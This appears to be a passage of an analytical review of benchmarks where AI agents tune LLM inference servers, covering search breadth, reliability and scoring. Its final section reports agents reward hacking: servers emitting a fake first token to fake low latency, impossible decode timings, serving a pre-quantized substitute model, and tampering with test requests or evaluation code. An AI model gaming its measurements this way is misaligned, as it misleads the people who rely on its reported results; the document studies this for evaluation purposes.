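| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, H100 | 1.9 ± 0.4 | 6.3 ± 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 2.2 | 5 of 12 |
| Mistral-7B, A100 | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 3.7 ± 2.7 | 8.4 ± 3.7 | 1.2 ± 0.1 | 2.6 | 7 of 12 |

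The apparent success of Qwen3-8B's aggregate depends on a strange prefill result. One failed run and two servers at about 62× would produce exactly the published average and error. If Qwen's PyTorch server was about as fast as Mistral's, a 62× speedup would put the first token at 14 milliseconds, but the arithmetic for a prompt of this length takes about 60 milliseconds even at the H100's full 8-bit speed. Either the Qwen baseline was several times slower than Mistral's, or the timing missed part of the prefill. If Mistral's prefill result replaced Qwen's, the Qwen aggregate would be 5.8×.

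DeepSeek-V2-Lite is a mixture-of-experts model. Each token passes through only some of its weights, so engines need different code to serve it. Seven of the 12 runs failed, including all three in the throughput scenario, where the server broke down or the integrity gate rejected it. On the A100, two of the three decode runs counted as 1×, so the third must have reached about 9×. The agent could evidently build a fast server on that GPU, but not reliably.

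*InferenceBench* concludes from the A100 runs that the agent is "not strategically optimizing inference" but using a recipe that works better on some hardware. The drop in valid runs on unfamiliar setups is consistent with this conclusion, and so is GPT-5.4's improvement when the prompt named a different engine. An agent that compared engines on its own would not have needed that instruction.

The speedups are weaker evidence, because smaller speedups are also all that the A100 allows. Its peak 16-bit speed is about a third of the H100's, so an average Scenario A prompt takes at least 0.38 seconds instead of 0.12. The PyTorch server probably slows down by less than that, since it runs far below the hardware limit on the H100. The A100 also has no arithmetic units for the 8-bit floating-point format that many H100 configurations use. Storing weights in that format can still speed up decode,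 but not the arithmetic of prefill, so even a careful engineer would get a smaller prefill speedup on the A100.

A parameter search on the A100 and on the two other models would show how much of the decline is due to the agent. If the search also reached only about 1.2× for prefill on the A100, GPT-5.4's result there would be as good as could be expected. Comparing the launch scripts would test the recipe explanation more directly, because it would show whether the agent used the same settings for every model and GPU.

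## How widely agents search

If agents follow a recipe, their transcripts should show few experiments. *InferenceBench* checked this with counts from the launch scripts, server logs and transcripts of its 180 runs from April 2026. The agent ended with vLLM in 169 runs (94%), SGLang in one and a custom server in another. The other nine runs left no usable launch script. No agent submitted TensorRT-LLM, although it appears in the prompt.

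### One configuration per run

Agents also tried few vLLM configurations, meaning distinct sets of non-default options. 31% of the runs launched none, 61% launched one, 6% two, and 2% three or more. The median run restarted its server once, and 81% of restarts used the same options as before, so most were repairs or repetitions. Even when agents began with a ready-made vLLM server, the median rose only to two configurations, while a search program could try a few dozen in the same time.

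The counts measure how many alternatives an agent launched, not how good its first choice was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually combined 8-bit weights with larger batch limits, prefix caching and some speculative decoding, and a single configuration like this can be fast.

The counts also cover only options passed to vLLM on the command line, so an agent that spent two hours writing its own server would appear to have tried nothing. The 2% figure is about four of 180 runs, but another table in *InferenceBench* lists nine runs that launched at least three configurations and then failed a gate. This discrepancy doesn't change the overall picture, because 105 of the 117 valid runs ended with vLLM after at most one non-default configuration.

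### Ideas that agents mentioned but did not test

Quantization comes up in 96% of the transcripts, chunked prefill in 97%, speculative decoding in 84% and prefix caching in 74%. *InferenceBench* concludes that the agents knew the relevant techniques but rarely tested them in controlled experiments.

A mention is weak evidence that an agent knew a technique, though, because the prompt lists quantization and chunked prefill, and vLLM's help text, which agents often read, covers all four techniques. Some agents also misunderstood what they read. When *InferenceBench* removed the list of optimizations from the prompt, GPT-5.4 never tried quantizing the weights (storing them in fewer bits) in most of its runs. It confused weight quantization with the number format of the KV cache and concluded that quantization did not help.

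The difference is large in the decode scenario, where the GPU reads far more weights than cache for each token. Halving the cache reduces the data read by about 2%, while halving the weights reduces it by 48%. An agent that changed only the cache format would correctly measure almost no gain, and then wrongly reject halving the weights as well.

Claude Opus 4.7 chose better with the same short prompt. In the decode and combined scenarios, it prioritized speculative decoding over batch limits, which matter less there. So a lack of knowledge, as well as a lack of testing, held some agents back.

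### Two traces

One of GPT-5.4's prefill runs is an example of a controlled search. The agent kept a working vLLM server as its reference and built a more aggressive variant. The variant was faster in a short speed test but did not hold up in a longer one, so the agent went back to the reference. It then switched on eager execution, which turns off CUDA graphs. The time to first token improved slightly, and the slowest requests became faster. Finally, the agent limited the batch to one request, which suits a scenario without simultaneous requests.

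After the failure, the agent returned to a known server and added one setting at a time, so it could tell what each setting did. The search was still narrow, since all four configurations used the same engine. This agent's prefill runs averaged 238 milliseconds, compared with 166 for the best parameter search.

In a run of the combined scenario, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 launched vLLM with 8-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, then launched the same configuration again. Next it switched on eager execution without completing a measurement in between. For the fourth launch, it went back to unquantized weights and the default cache format. That server crashed, and the agent had nothing to submit. Even if the launch had worked, the agent could not have told which of the two changes had affected the speed.

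Changing two settings at once is not a mistake in itself. SMAC and TPE often change many at once, but they can always return to the best configuration they have measured. Opus 4.6 had neither a series of measurements to learn from nor a working server to fall back on.

### What one measurement costs

Agents might test so little because each test takes too long. The time for a full evaluation follows from the published parameters:

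number of requests × (TTFT + answer length × TPOT) / requests in progress

On default vLLM, an average decode answer takes 134 seconds (7,373 tokens at 18.2 milliseconds each), so 64 answers in a row take 143 minutes. The table gives the equivalent estimate for each of the four scenarios, excluding server launch and accuracy testing. The estimates for A and D assume B's time per token, and the estimate for C uses measured throughput.

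| Scenario | Requests | Average answer, tokens | Full pass on default vLLM | Passes in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prefill | 128 | 922 | 37 min | 3 |
| B: decode | 64 | 7,373 | 143 min | 0 |
| C: throughput | 768 | 922 | 2–4 min | 30 or more |
| D: all three | 96 | 1,843 | 14 min | 8 |

An agent that ran only full evaluations could not compare even two decode servers. But agents could also use the script's quick mode, and the published traces show them doing so. *InferenceBench* does not report how often agents used each mode, or which one the search programs used. It does report that a search could launch and evaluate a configuration in minutes, which rules out full evaluations in the decode scenario.

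Measurement time limits how far an agent can search in two hours, but it cannot explain a median of one configuration. On default vLLM, generating five 500-token answers takes about 45 seconds and provides about 2,500 token timings. With one request at a time, this should be enough to detect a 10% difference, and the best search result was almost seven times as fast as the default. Speculative decoding needs more varied text, because its speed depends on how predictable the answer is. If a launch and a quick test together take five minutes, an agent that spends half an hour on installation still has time for 18 configurations.

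A decode run by Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that agents may also stop searching to avoid breaking a working solution. The agent had a working vLLM server after 28 minutes and measured 15.7 milliseconds per token in the quick test. It tried two small changes, and one restart ran out of memory. For roughly the last 90 minutes, it only checked that the server was ready and restated its plan, explaining that "further changes risk breaking the deployment".

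The scoring rule did not justify so much caution. The server's speedup was about 2.6×. Suppose a bolder configuration had a probability *p* of reaching 12× and otherwise broke the server, which counts as 1×. The expected score is then 1 + 11*p*, which exceeds 2.6 when *p* is above about 15%. The risk was smaller than this calculation assumes, because the agent could have saved its old launch script and restored it after a failure. All three of Opus 4.5's decode runs in the main results counted as 1×, so if this was one of them, the caution did not protect the server.

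### More hours for the same agents

*InferenceBench* also gave three older Claude models time limits of one, two, four and eight hours. Opus 4.5's aggregate speedup rose from 2.42× with one hour to 3.37× with two, then fell to 3.31× with four and 3.24× with eight. Sonnet 4.5 followed the same pattern, with 1.92×, 2.96×, 2.92× and 2.81×. Haiku 4.5 stayed close to the baseline, rising from 1.05× with one hour to 1.35× with eight.

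*InferenceBench* attributes the slight declines partly to a higher rate of failed and invalid runs, some of which it flagged for cheating. But the declines are no more than 0.15, while the two-hour results have standard errors of about 1.0, so the declines may be due to chance. Errors this large could also hide a moderate gain. Still, nothing suggests that these agents were approaching the 11.53× that SMAC reached in two hours.

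These runs are further evidence that slow measurement was not the main obstacle. In eight hours, even default vLLM can complete three full passes of the decode workload, and a quick test takes far less time than a full pass. If slow tests had been holding agents back, the agents should have improved with this much time.

### Breadth of exploration in machine learning research

An agent can test many configurations without varying them much. In the first version of *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of eight tasks in which agents try to improve published machine learning code, agents that explored more broadly got better results. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) qualified this finding using a larger version of the benchmark. They compared six search strategies on 18 tasks from areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. All six strategies used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor. They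 ran each strategy three times per task, for a total of 324 runs of 100 experiments each.

The score is the improvement on hidden test data, divided by the distance between the worst and best possible values. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% scores 0.10. Karpathy's Autoresearch, which Ferreira and colleagues also used, keeps a change only if it improves the validation result. This greedy strategy averaged 0.192. The AI Scientist v2, which maintains a tree of partial solutions and expands the most promising ones, averaged 0.193. The other four strategies scored between 0.132 and 0.178, so more complicated searches did not generally score higher.

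To measure diversity, Zou and colleagues converted every version of the code into a vector and counted clusters of similar versions. This count had almost no rank correlation with the score (0.01). Scores were slightly higher in runs that moved farther from the original code (0.12) and slightly lower in runs that explored in more scattered directions (−0.14). Both correlations are too weak to rely on, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for the 12 measures the study tested.

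Pooling all the tasks also makes the correlations hard to interpret. The six strategies averaged about 0.01 on one task and 0.89 on another. Such differences between tasks could hide an effect of diversity within a task or create a false one. The near tie between the greedy strategy and tree search is easier to interpret because both worked on the same tasks.

The number of experiments had a more visible effect. The first improvement came on average between the 9th and 16th experiment, depending on the strategy, and autoresearch reached its best result around the 91st. An agent that stopped after one or two tries would often have gained nothing. Early gains are easier in serving, where a well-known option such as 8-bit weights can help immediately.

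Greedy search did well on tasks where small changes often helped, and poorly where most small changes failed. Zou and colleagues therefore built a seventh strategy, which starts greedily and opens several branches when progress stalls. It averaged 0.208, a small lead, and the researchers sorted the tasks into the two kinds only after the runs, but the rule is easy to apply. For example, an agent that has stopped improving vLLM could open a new branch by trying another engine. GPT-5.4's throughput more than doubled when the prompt required it to use TGI instead.

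### Searching without an imposed strategy

In *FML-bench*, a program around the language model determined how the search proceeded. A strong agent may not need such a program, according to *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, October 2026), where "harness" means scaffold. The paper reports tests on MLE-bench competitions, mainly with GLM 5.2 and with one A100 per run.

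One experiment split an agent's 24 hours into a series of sessions and compared four rules for starting the next one: continue from the latest solution, continue from the best, balance good solutions against rarely tried ones, or start from scratch. The largest difference between any two rules was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboards, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. When the agent instead had a single session for the whole 24 hours and was prompted to continue whenever it stopped, it won medals significantly more often than under any of the four rules.

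Adding agents did not help either. On 14 competitions, the single session won medals in 55.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for three agents working in parallel and 33.3% for three parallel agents that could message each other. The single session matched or beat four published scaffolds with every strong model tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of those scaffolds had a higher average, though the margins of error overlapped.

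*InferenceBench* used similar scaffolds, with one long session and automatic restarts, yet its agents hardly searched at all. Newer models may explain part of the contrast. Brilliantov and colleagues also gave the agent a tool that registers a submission at any time, so later experiments cannot damage it. In *InferenceBench*, the agent has to leave one running server and one launch script, and it can lose its result if it experiments on these without a backup. Better instructions can partly compensate, as the prompt with an experimental routine did for Claude Opus 4.7.

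### Hundreds of experiments on one training task

The most extensive searches come from a task in which agents speed up the training of a small language model. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes 153 runs with 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. Its goal was to change the training recipe of a 124-million-parameter model so that the model reached a fixed prediction error in as few training steps as possible. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the latest human record claim was 2,600.

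To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with fixed random seeds and beat the target by a small margin on average. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and usually continued only the best one after about 24 hours. The table shows a selection of the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. "Gap closed" is the share of the 690-step gap between the starting recipe and the human record that the agent closed.

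| Model and scaffold | Fewest steps | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at the end | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 2,726 | 41% | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 2,920 | 36% | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 2,974 | 22% | 45.8% | 713 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 3,042 | 19% | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, Pi | 3,232 | 7% | 8.4% | 489 | 3.7 |
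| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 3,234 | 8% | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |

GPT-5.5 also took part in *InferenceBench*, at a lower reasoning setting. On the training task, it ran about seven experiments per hour, which would make 14 in two hours. Fable 5 averaged one experiment every 15 minutes, longer than a quick server test takes, and still ran hundreds. Narrow search is therefore not a fixed trait of language-model agents. The training task makes experiments easy, because one command trains the model and reports the result, and a failed attempt does not destroy an earlier record. Agents also had instructions to keep beating their current best, but the *InferenceBench* prompt included a similar instruction, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

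Fable 5 kept improving long after the first day, unlike the older Claude models given extra hours in *InferenceBench*. But more experiments did not guarantee a better result. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many as Opus 5 yet closed less of the gap.

Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with similar ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models rejected ideas after one unlucky run or a crash caused by their own code. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests with three random seeds and retested old ideas after the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned. When single changes stopped helping Fable 5, it tried pairs of changes that made results worse individually but better together.

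The order of the top models is less certain than it appears in the table. Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, more than the 35 steps between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Fable 5 also ran three times as long as Opus 5. Fable 5's 81.7% may be slightly too low, because Prime Intellect's stricter check added 40 steps to the starting recipe but not to the human record. If the record also needed 40 more steps, the figure would be about 87%.

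None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported an earlier experiment with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which took about 10,000 training runs and reached a record of 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline at the time. Prime Intellect suspected that those agents had focused too much on solutions already published online, so it cut off internet access in August. It could not tell whether the lack of new ideas came from the task or from the models. The lack of new methods matters less for the serving task, because the search programs beat every agent's aggregate using only documented options.

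## Whether agents finish with a working server

After finding a fast configuration, an agent still has to leave a working server that uses it. In the April 2026 runs of *InferenceBench*, about a third of the agents' attempts ended without a valid server.

### Outcomes of the 180 runs

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both gates | 117 | 65.0% |
| Failed the accuracy test | 23 | 12.8% |
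| Did not complete the accuracy test | 11 | 6.1% |
| Flagged by the integrity gate | 11 | 6.1% |
| No usable server at the final evaluation | 18 | 10.0% |

Only 11 of the 63 failures were due to cheating. Most of the others were broken servers, including many of those that failed the accuracy test.

The failures were concentrated in certain combinations of agent and scenario. Ten of the 60 combinations failed all three runs, accounting for 30 of the 63 failures, and six of those ten were in the decode scenario. If every run had failed independently with a probability of 35%, only two or three combinations would be expected to fail all three. Running an agent again after a failure therefore helps less than one would expect from the average pass rate.

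Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, found similar consistency in a different field. They gave coding agents three attempts at each stage of an analysis of fruit-fly behavior, and in 73% of agent–task pairs, the attempts either all passed or all failed.

### How a good server gets lost

The benchmark scores a server freshly launched from start_server.sh, which can differ from the one the agent measured. This happens if the agent edited the script after its last good measurement, or if the script relies on software that exists only in the agent's session. *InferenceBench* also mentions servers that fell back to the CPU and were too slow to complete the final evaluation.

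An agent can guard against most of these failures by saving each working script with its measured speed. In the 63 failed runs, *InferenceBench* found no clear case of an agent returning to an earlier, simpler script after an unsuccessful experiment. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's run in the combined scenario ended with a crashed launch rather than a return to an earlier script.

GPT-5.4 was more careful in one of its combined-scenario runs. Its first vLLM server was only 1.1 times as fast as the baseline. The agent raised the batch limit, which improved throughput, and then added prefix caching, which improved the combined score in a quick test. It also tried a different number format for the KV cache, but this slowed decoding, so it undid that change and submitted the server with the higher batch limit and prefix caching.

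More agents went back to earlier versions in a later test on another task, *Accelerate Bench* (November 2026). They restored an earlier version or chose among versions in 206 of 480 runs, usually citing earlier test results. In 70 cases where an agent followed one correct version with another, the new version was faster than the one before it 36 times but faster than all earlier ones only 26 times. An agent that submits its latest working version will therefore often submit one that is slower than its best.

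Separating experiments from the submission removes part of the risk. In Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, agents explicitly publish versions and the last one published counts as the submission, but a third of the runs still failed.

### Best-seen scores

*InferenceBench* rescored every run by the best valid server the agent had fully evaluated at any time, whether or not the agent submitted it. This separates agents' ability to find a good server from their ability to keep it. The table compares the best agent in each scenario with the best parameter search. The aggregate for searches of vLLM alone is calculated from the published scenario results.

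| | A: prefill | B: decode | C: throughput | D: all three | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, submitted servers | 3.69× | 12.03× | 33.93× | 3.66× | 8.62× |
| Best agent, best-seen servers | 7.84× | 18.07× | 37.21× | 4.40× | 12.34× |
| Best search, vLLM only | 4.48× | 15.23× | 46.70× | 5.69× | 11.60× |
| Best search, any engine | 5.06× | 15.23× | 89.00× | 6.10× | 14.30× |

For prefill and decode, agents found faster servers than any search did but then failed to submit them. For throughput and the combined scenario, even the agents' best servers were slower than the ones the searches found. *InferenceBench* concludes that agents trail search because of poor reliability and discipline rather than a limit on what they can do. That fits the first two scenarios, but in the other two the agents mostly failed to find a good configuration.

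The 12.34× figure also combines the best results of different agents, and no single agent came close to it. "Best of three" takes an agent's fastest submitted server in each scenario, while the best-seen score still averages all three runs.

| Agent | Submitted | Best-seen | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.08× | 9.44× | 10.69× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.16× | 8.12× | 7.54× |
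| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.89× | 7.77× | 5.49× |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 4.22× | 6.81× | 6.66× |
| GLM-5 | 6.20× | 6.36× | 8.24× |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 5.08× | 5.54× | 6.95× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.25× | 2.65× | 2.56× |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 1.55× | 1.55× | 1.68× |

Opus 4.6 lost the most. Its aggregate doubles, so the product of its four scenario results rises sixteenfold. Prefill must explain part of that rise, because all three of its prefill runs counted as 1×. But no agent's best-seen prefill result exceeded 7.84×, so Opus 4.6 must also have lost good servers in other scenarios.

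GLM-5's score hardly changes under the rescoring, and *InferenceBench* takes this as a sign that the agent kept the working servers it found. But a score can also stay the same because the agent never measured a good server. Three of GLM-5's 12 runs failed, and the small change means that it had little of value to lose in those three. GPT-5.2 Codex gained nothing from the rescoring either, although it failed all six of its decode and throughput runs.

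### How far to trust the best-seen scores

Best-seen scores are biased upwards because each is the highest of several noisy measurements. If an agent measures five equally fast servers, each with a random error of about 5%, the highest result will be about 6% too high on average. Choosing the best of 15 agents in each scenario adds to the bias.

Agents also gave the intermediate servers an easier test, measuring them on the development requests in a session where everything was already installed. Some of these servers might have failed when launched in a fresh container. The prefill result of 7.84× corresponds to 107 milliseconds, less than the roughly 120 milliseconds that the H100 needs at its full 16-bit speed, so either the server calculated with 8-bit numbers or the measurement missed some of the work.

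All 12 of Sonnet 4.6's submitted servers passed, yet its best-seen score is 17% higher than its submitted score. Some of that difference may come from better configurations that it discarded, and some from measurement error. Small gains from rescoring are therefore hard to interpret, but the doubling for Opus 4.6 is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

The rescoring also has a bias in the other direction because it counts only full evaluations, and a full decode evaluation takes more than two hours on default vLLM. If an agent measured a moderately fast decode server only in quick mode and then lost it, the best-seen score leaves that server out.

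### Variation between runs

The same agent often did well in one run and badly in the next. For each scenario and pair of seeds, *InferenceBench* divided the 15 agents into quartiles by speed and measured how many quartiles each agent moved between its best and worst run. Scores range from 0, for an agent that stayed in the same quartile, to 3, for one that moved from the top quartile to the bottom. Scores can be fractional because tied agents share their places.

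| Scenario | Median movement | Agents at 0.25 or less | Between 0.25 and 1.25 | Above 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prefill | 2.0 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| B: decode | 1.0 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| C: throughput | 1.0 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| D: all three | 2.0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |

In almost half of the 60 combinations, the agent moved by more than 1.25 groups. Decode has the most stable agents, partly because six agents failed all three of their decode runs and so stayed near the bottom every time.

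The seeds probably explain little of this variation. Default vLLM's standard errors are only 3% to 4% of its average speedups, while Sonnet 4.6's standard error on decode is 27% of its average. Most of the variation must come from what the agents did, including whether their final server worked. A single run of each agent would have produced a very different ranking.

### Reliable agents above larger models

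Of the top two agents, only Sonnet 4.6 had no failed runs. It finished well ahead of the three Opus models, which belong to Anthropic's larger and more expensive line. *InferenceBench* attributes this to Sonnet 4.6's restraint. The agent usually stayed with vLLM and a few well-supported options. Once it had a fast server, it often spent the remaining time checking the launch script and avoided risky changes near the deadline. The larger models more often tried newly installed software or aggressive optimizations that left the server broken or invalid.

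Luck may have played a small part in Sonnet 4.6's perfect record. If every agent had had the average 65% chance of passing each run, the chance that at least one of the 15 agents would pass all 12 runs would have been about 8%.

Sonnet 4.6's lead over second-placed GLM-5 seems to come from reliability. GLM-5's published averages and errors are consistent with one failed run each in prefill, decode and throughput, and with valid servers at about 4.7×, 6.2× and 39×. With its 3.7× in the combined scenario, where all three runs passed, this gives an aggregate of about 8.0×, almost equal to Sonnet 4.6's 8.08×. GLM-5's working servers were thus about as fast, but it delivered nine, compared with Sonnet 4.6's 12.

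The ranking depends on server speed as well as reliability. GPT-5.4 passed ten runs, one more than GLM-5, but finished three places lower because its servers were slower.

No larger model had a higher best-seen aggregate than Sonnet 4.6, which remains first with 9.44×. This weighs against the suggestion in *InferenceBench* that stronger models reach higher peaks but fail more often. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Inference Optimization by AI Agents* reports that several larger models found faster configurations during their runs but submitted worse or invalid servers. That may be true in single scenarios, and Opus 4.6 clearly found much better servers than it submitted. Opus 4.7 stays in 13th place at 2.65×, so it had few good servers to lose in these runs.

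These results apply to the April runs, since Yeon's June update rescored or reran some of the models.

### A stricter experimental routine

The standard prompt already told agents to measure the effect of their changes and keep a stable server. *InferenceBench* tested a stricter version on GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. It required the agent to:

- measure a baseline before optimizing anything
- change exactly one variable in each experiment
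- write down every proposal and its result before going on
- reserve the last 15 minutes for validation

The prompt did not recommend any engine, optimization or value. In a separate experiment, the agents received the standard task with a working but untuned vLLM server, which the new prompt described as a correct starting point to improve. The table shows both experiments, with the SMAC search of vLLM's settings for comparison. The aggregate for Opus 4.7 with the ready-made server is calculated from its four published averages.

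| Agent and condition | A: prefill | C: throughput | Aggregate | Valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, standard | 1.07× | 19.02× | 2.25× | 5 of 12 |
| Opus 4.7, strict routine | 4.58× | 36.76× | 8.61× | 11 of 12 |
| Opus 4.7, ready-made server | 4.31× | 35.22× | 7.8× | 11 of 12 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 3.53× | 25.84× | 5.08× | 10 of 12 |
| GPT-5.4, strict routine | 3.39× | 26.90× | 5.51× | 11 of 12 |
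| GPT-5.4, ready-made server | 3.71× | 27.41× | 6.17× | 12 of 12 |
| SMAC search of vLLM | 4.37× | 46.70× | 11.53× | – |

For GPT-5.4, the routine mainly made the results steadier. Its standard error in the combined scenario fell from 1.37 to 0.31, but it gained only one valid run out of 12, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.7 rose from five valid runs to 11, a difference that would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

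*InferenceBench* concludes that the routine improved reliability more than peak performance, but the figures for Opus 4.7 suggest that it improved both. With the standard prompt, Opus 4.7 produced no valid decode server, and the valid servers it did produce were slow. The averages are consistent with one prefill server at about 1.2×, one combined server at about 1.8×, and three throughput servers at around 19×. If all 12 runs had passed with servers like these, with decode servers matching default vLLM, the aggregate would have been only about 3.1×. Most of the rise to 8.61× must therefore come from faster servers.

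The experiment does not show which of the four rules helped. A measured baseline gives the agent something to return to, and the written log makes it easier to find the best version. In the final 15 minutes, the agent can catch a launch script that no longer works.

### Starting from a working server

The ready-made server had a similar effect on Opus 4.7, raising its decode result from 1.00× to 8.64×, compared with 2.25× for untuned vLLM. The agent could evidently tune a working server, so much of its trouble in the standard runs was probably in getting a server to work.

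Horstmann and colleagues similarly found that their agents passed several stages of the fruit-fly analysis in isolation but failed the same stages more often when they had to build the complete analysis. Errors from earlier stages were not the only cause, because the researchers graded some of these stages independently of earlier ones.

Giving GPT-5.4 a ready-made server eliminated both failures but improved little besides decode. The agents tended to protect the server and left it alone after one or two small changes.

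### The gap that remained

Opus 4.7's aggregate was still 25% below SMAC's with the strict routine and about 32% below with the ready-made server. GPT-5.4's was 52% and 46% below, respectively. *InferenceBench* reports no test of both remedies together, and neither experiment included Sonnet 4.6.

Under the strict routine, about three-fifths of Opus 4.7's remaining gap, on a logarithmic scale, came from the combined scenario, where it reached only about 2.7×, less than half of SMAC's 5.69×. Its throughput result was about a fifth below SMAC's. Its prefill result was slightly better than those of the three vLLM searches, and its decode result of 11.91× fell within their range.

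The rule of changing one variable at a time may contribute to this gap, since it makes it harder to find settings that help only in combination. The rule also doesn't prompt agents to consider another engine, and agents with the ready-made server rarely tried one. GPT-5.4 gained more from being required to use TGI than from either remedy.

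## Servers that improve the measurement and not the service

Of the 63 failed runs in *InferenceBench*, 11 failed because the integrity gate flagged them for breaking the rules. In the clearest cases, the agent had raised its speed score without making the service faster, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Moving the delay out of sight

Scenarios A and B each measure the delay in only part of a response, so a server can move its delay into the part that isn't measured. In Scenario B, for example, a server could spend 20 seconds computing a whole answer and then send it all at once. The user would wait 20 seconds, but the measured time per token would be close to zero.

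Two agents, GPT-5.3 Codex at medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.2, independently exploited the prefill measurement. Their servers sent a single space as soon as a request arrived, and only then began to process the prompt. The client recorded a time to first token (TTFT) of less than 3 milliseconds, although the H100 needs about 60 milliseconds for such a prompt even at its full 8-bit speed. The model then generated a real answer, so the accuracy test could not detect the exploit. A comment in GPT-5.2's code mentioned the fake first piece of text, which shows that its exploit was deliberate.

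A time of 3 milliseconds is a 280× speedup over the baseline's 840 milliseconds. GPT-5.2's published prefill average of 3.12× is consistent with two valid runs and one counted as 1×. If the run counted as 1× was the flagged one and the gate had missed it, the prefill average would have been about 96×, and the agent's aggregate would have risen from 3.82× to 9.0×, enough for first place.

The other published case is the decode run with the impossible 6.4 nanoseconds per token, also by GPT-5.3 Codex at medium effort. Its server reported 118 million tokens per second, and at that rate a typical answer would take 47 microseconds from the first token to the last. The server passed the accuracy test with 122 correct answers, the minimum required. *InferenceBench* suggests that it returned plausible answer letters or stored text. But guessing would have produced far fewer correct answers, so the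 model probably answered most of the exam questions properly and the server distorted only the timed requests.

### What the judge reads

The integrity gate is itself an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the final measurements, the launch script and the transcript of the run, and looks for four kinds of violation:

- returning prepared text without running the model
- replacing the model with another one
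- training the model on the exam questions
- forwarding requests to an outside service

The judge gives one verdict on forbidden data or prepared answers and another on forbidden models, and either can fail the run. A simpler rule-based check flagged only six of the 180 runs, so it would have missed at least five of the 11 that the judge flagged.

To test the judge, *InferenceBench* had GPT-5.4 judge every run again. Plain agreement would be a poor measure, because most runs are honest and two judges who never flagged anything would always agree. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

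κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*A* is the share of runs on which the judges agree, and *E* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags a run. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose each judge flags 11 of 180 runs, including nine that both flag. They agree on 176 runs (97.8%), but they would agree on 88.5% by chance, so κ is about 0.81.

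The two judges' agreement was high, at 0.82, but in the example they still disagree about four of the 13 runs that at least one of them flags. Their actual disagreements were mostly about decode runs, where aggressive speculative decoding can be hard to tell from cheating.

Two models can also miss the same problems. Sonnet 4.6 was both a judge and a competitor. It finished first in April, and the gate passed all 12 of its runs. *InferenceBench* does not report the second judge's verdicts on those runs separately.

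### What an audit of 50 runs can show

People also manually checked 50 runs chosen to cover all scenarios and both verdicts. They found no false alarms and one missed violation. One miss in 50 is 2%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval extends to 10.6%.

Even that is slightly too optimistic, because the judge can miss a violation only in a run it did not flag. If the sample included all 11 flagged runs, the one miss was among the other 39, a rate of 2.6% with an upper limit of about 13.5%. At that rate, the 117 valid runs would contain about three undetected violations, though the audit is compatible with as many as 15. The evidence on false alarms is weaker still. All 11 flags were correct, but with so few flags, the true share of false alarms could still be about a quarter.

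*InferenceBench* concludes that undetected cheating is unlikely to have inflated its results materially. The hardware limits support this for the crudest tricks, because one undetected fake first token would have raised an agent's prefill average above 90×, and the highest published average is 3.69×. Subtler violations, such as using a model from a forbidden source, would not produce such an extreme average.

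### More violations under a shorter prompt

Removing the list of possible optimizations from the prompt also changed how often agents broke the rules. The judge flagged six of Claude Opus 4.7's 12 runs and two of GPT-5.4's, compared with 6% of all runs in the main results. At that rate, two or more flags in 12 runs would occur by chance about one time in six, so GPT-5.4's result is weak evidence of an increase. Six flags would almost never occur by chance. *InferenceBench* describes the increase for Opus 4.7 as sharp but does not give that agent's count under the standard prompt.

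The rules had not changed, but the missing list had named several ways to quantize a model, and without it agents looked elsewhere. In one decode run, GPT-5.4 searched the web for an 8-bit version of Mistral-7B, found one published by Red Hat, and served it under the original model's name. That run's raw speedup of 4.56× appeared to be the best of GPT-5.4's decode runs. Opus 4.7 made the same kind of substitution in many of its flagged runs.

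In its other flagged run, GPT-5.4 changed the test requests to make them faster to serve, and Opus 4.7 tampered with the evaluation code or its inputs in two runs. None of this affected the final scores, because the benchmark repeats the evaluation with its own requests outside the agent's environment.

### The ready-made 8-bit model

*InferenceBench* treats the Red Hat model as a substitution, on the grounds that agents may quantize the model themselves but may not use a version that someone else has quantized. The printed prompt is less clear. It requires the agent to use the given model and allows quantization, but forbids "a different architecture or a pre-distilled 'tiny' model". The Red Hat version has the same architecture and number of weights, so neither ban covers it.

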